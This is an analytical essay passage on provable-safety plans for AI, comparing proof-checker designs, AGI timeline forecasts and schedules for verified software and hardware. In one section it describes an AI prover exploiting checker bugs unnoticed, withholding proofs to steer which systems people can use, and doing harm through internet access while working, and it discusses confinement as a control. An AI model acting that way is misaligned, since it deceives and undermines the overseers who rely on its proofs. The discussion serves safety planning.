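The 2024 framework paper proposed a prover whose safety would come partly from knowing only mathematics and computer science. In 2026, general-purpose models write many of the proofs instead. Yao used GPT-5.4 and Sergey used Claude. ARIA had already cancelled its plan to train specialised AI. Harmonic's Aristotle and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code are more specialised, but neither shows that a prover has to be as isolated as the paper proposed, or that its developers want that isolation.

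Dalrymple and his co-authors were right that near-expert provers would come soon, but their argument that those provers would be safe does not apply to a model trained on most of the internet.

Tegmark and Omohundro rely instead on the proof checker, which works regardless of the aims of the AI that wrote the proof. Such a checker becomes more valuable as AI takes over research. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI systems might eventually produce much of the analysis of their own safety, and that people would then have to treat that evidence as open to manipulation.

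But a checker protects people only against false proofs. The specification, the checker itself and the hardware must still be sound, and an AI that found a bug in the checker could exploit it unnoticed among millions of lines of proof. Two other risks remain:

- The AI may hold back a proof it could have found. A checker can't detect this, and if only proved systems may run, the AI would influence which systems people can use. Running several unrelated provers would make this harder.
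- The AI may do harm while it works. An agent that writes proofs may also be able to run programs and use the internet, and the finished proof says nothing about what else it did.

Harm of this kind is a practical concern, since autonomous AI agents were involved in several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026. The framework's original design addresses it by letting the prover do nothing except add proved facts to a library. Developers could confine a general-purpose model in the same way, giving it no internet access and allowing it to output only proofs. The model would still contain far more information about people and computers than the original design calls for.

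### What forecasters now expect

Tegmark and Omohundro took their deadlines of 2027 and 2032 from two questions on Metaculus. The first is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer language puzzles and school mathematics questions, and learn an old video game. The second is about the "first general AI system", which has to pass a harder Turing test, show expert knowledge in many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 2028 and October 2032. Over three years, the first forecast had moved about a year later and the second had hardly changed.

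The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI takeover, expects dangerous AI sooner. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, the project's forecasts moved only slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

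METR's report then changed them considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

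The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

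| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus in 2023 | "Weakly general" AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus in July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus in 2023 | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 |
| Metaculus in July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
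| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047 or 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. AI could take over AI research without being able to build a model car, so the Metaculus date for general AI may be later than the date that matters for safety. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures also predate METR's report.

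The evidence for the shortest forecasts is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, acceleration on this scale by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but the new forecast depends heavily on a single report. The project's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and its forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

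Other writers are more cautious. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, which show that the length of task its AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real research is messier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people who fear an AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

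The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. A provable-safety plan should therefore be tested against several deadlines.

### What each piece of work waits for

Part of L in every plan has nothing to do with AI, as the last column of this table shows.

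| Piece of work | AI ability it waits for | Does it exist? | Which plans need it | Limits other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with proofs | Writing large programs with proofs and keeping the proofs up to date | For single functions and existing cryptographic libraries; not shown for a new operating system | All three | Expert review; persuading users to switch |
| Specifications | Drafting and criticising formal rules, and finding cases where drafts differ | Partly, for narrow software | All three | Agreement on what the rules should be |
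| World models | Writing models that experts can audit, with honest limits on error | For some known or controlled settings | The 2024 framework; Tegmark and Omohundro for hardware and biology | Experiments and measurements |
| Verified replacements for neural networks | Extracting algorithms from large networks | Only for small networks | Tegmark and Omohundro; optional in the 2024 framework | Some skills may have no short program |
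| Proof-checking hardware | Verifying chip designs and modelling physical attacks | Partly for the chip's logic; not for physical attacks | Tegmark and Omohundro; useful to the 2024 framework for enforcement | Factories, testing, old chips and international agreement |

### One schedule against three deadlines

A worked example shows which of these limits matters most. It assumes that Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts in January 2027, with the software and hardware work running at the same time. Every duration is also an assumption, since neither paper gives any. The hardware figures are the ones used earlier for replacing chips.

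| Step | Basic schedule, in years | AI does its share ten times faster | AI is faster and old equipment goes within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the specifications | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agree on them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write the code with proofs | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Move users to the new software | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Software total** | **8** | **5.3** | **3.3** |
| Design the chip and prove it correct | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
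| Manufacture and test it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Replace old chips | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Hardware total** | **11** | **8.3** | **4.3** |

The hardware takes longer in every column, so it determines when the plan is complete. The early deadline below is the end of 2027, by which the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. The middle deadline is October 2032, Metaculus's forecast, and the late one is the start of 2047, the year the superforecasters gave.

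| Deadline | Basic schedule, complete in January 2038 | Faster AI, complete in April 2035 | Faster AI and replacement, complete in April 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10 years late | 7 years late | 3 years late |
| October 2032 | 5 years late | 2½ years late | 1½ years early |
| Start of 2047 | 9 years early | 12 years early | 16 years early |

Under these assumptions, the full plan always misses the early deadline. Even if AI did its share instantly and nobody had to replace an old chip, manufacturing and testing would take two years, which is too long. Meeting the middle deadline depends on how fast governments and owners replace equipment, because speeding up the AI's work tenfold isn't enough by itself. The plan meets the late deadline with time to spare, even if several steps take twice as long as assumed.

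These results are optimistic. The schedule leaves out world models and the extraction of knowledge from neural networks, because nobody can soundly estimate how long they will take. It also allows only a year to agree on the rules. The columns and rows are not independent, because AI that works ten times faster would probably also help build more dangerous AI. The faster schedules are therefore most likely to apply when the deadline is early.

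A much smaller plan could meet the early deadline. Suppose a team plans to verify one widely used security library, allowing four months for the specification, one for the proof, three for expert review and three to distribute the verified version as a software update. If it started in January 2027, it would finish at the end of November. Results like Google DeepMind's make one month for the proof plausible, at least for cryptography. The work would protect only that library and would not solve the problem of controlling AGI.

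The other option is to postpone the deadline. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Under the fastest schedule above, a pause of a little over three years would be enough to meet the early deadline. It would give factories time to make chips and governments time to agree on rules, but it would help less with steps that need more capable AI. If extracting the knowledge in a large neural network requires a much better model, a pause in building better models would delay that step too. Researchers could still get more out of existing models, as Yao did with GPT-5.4.
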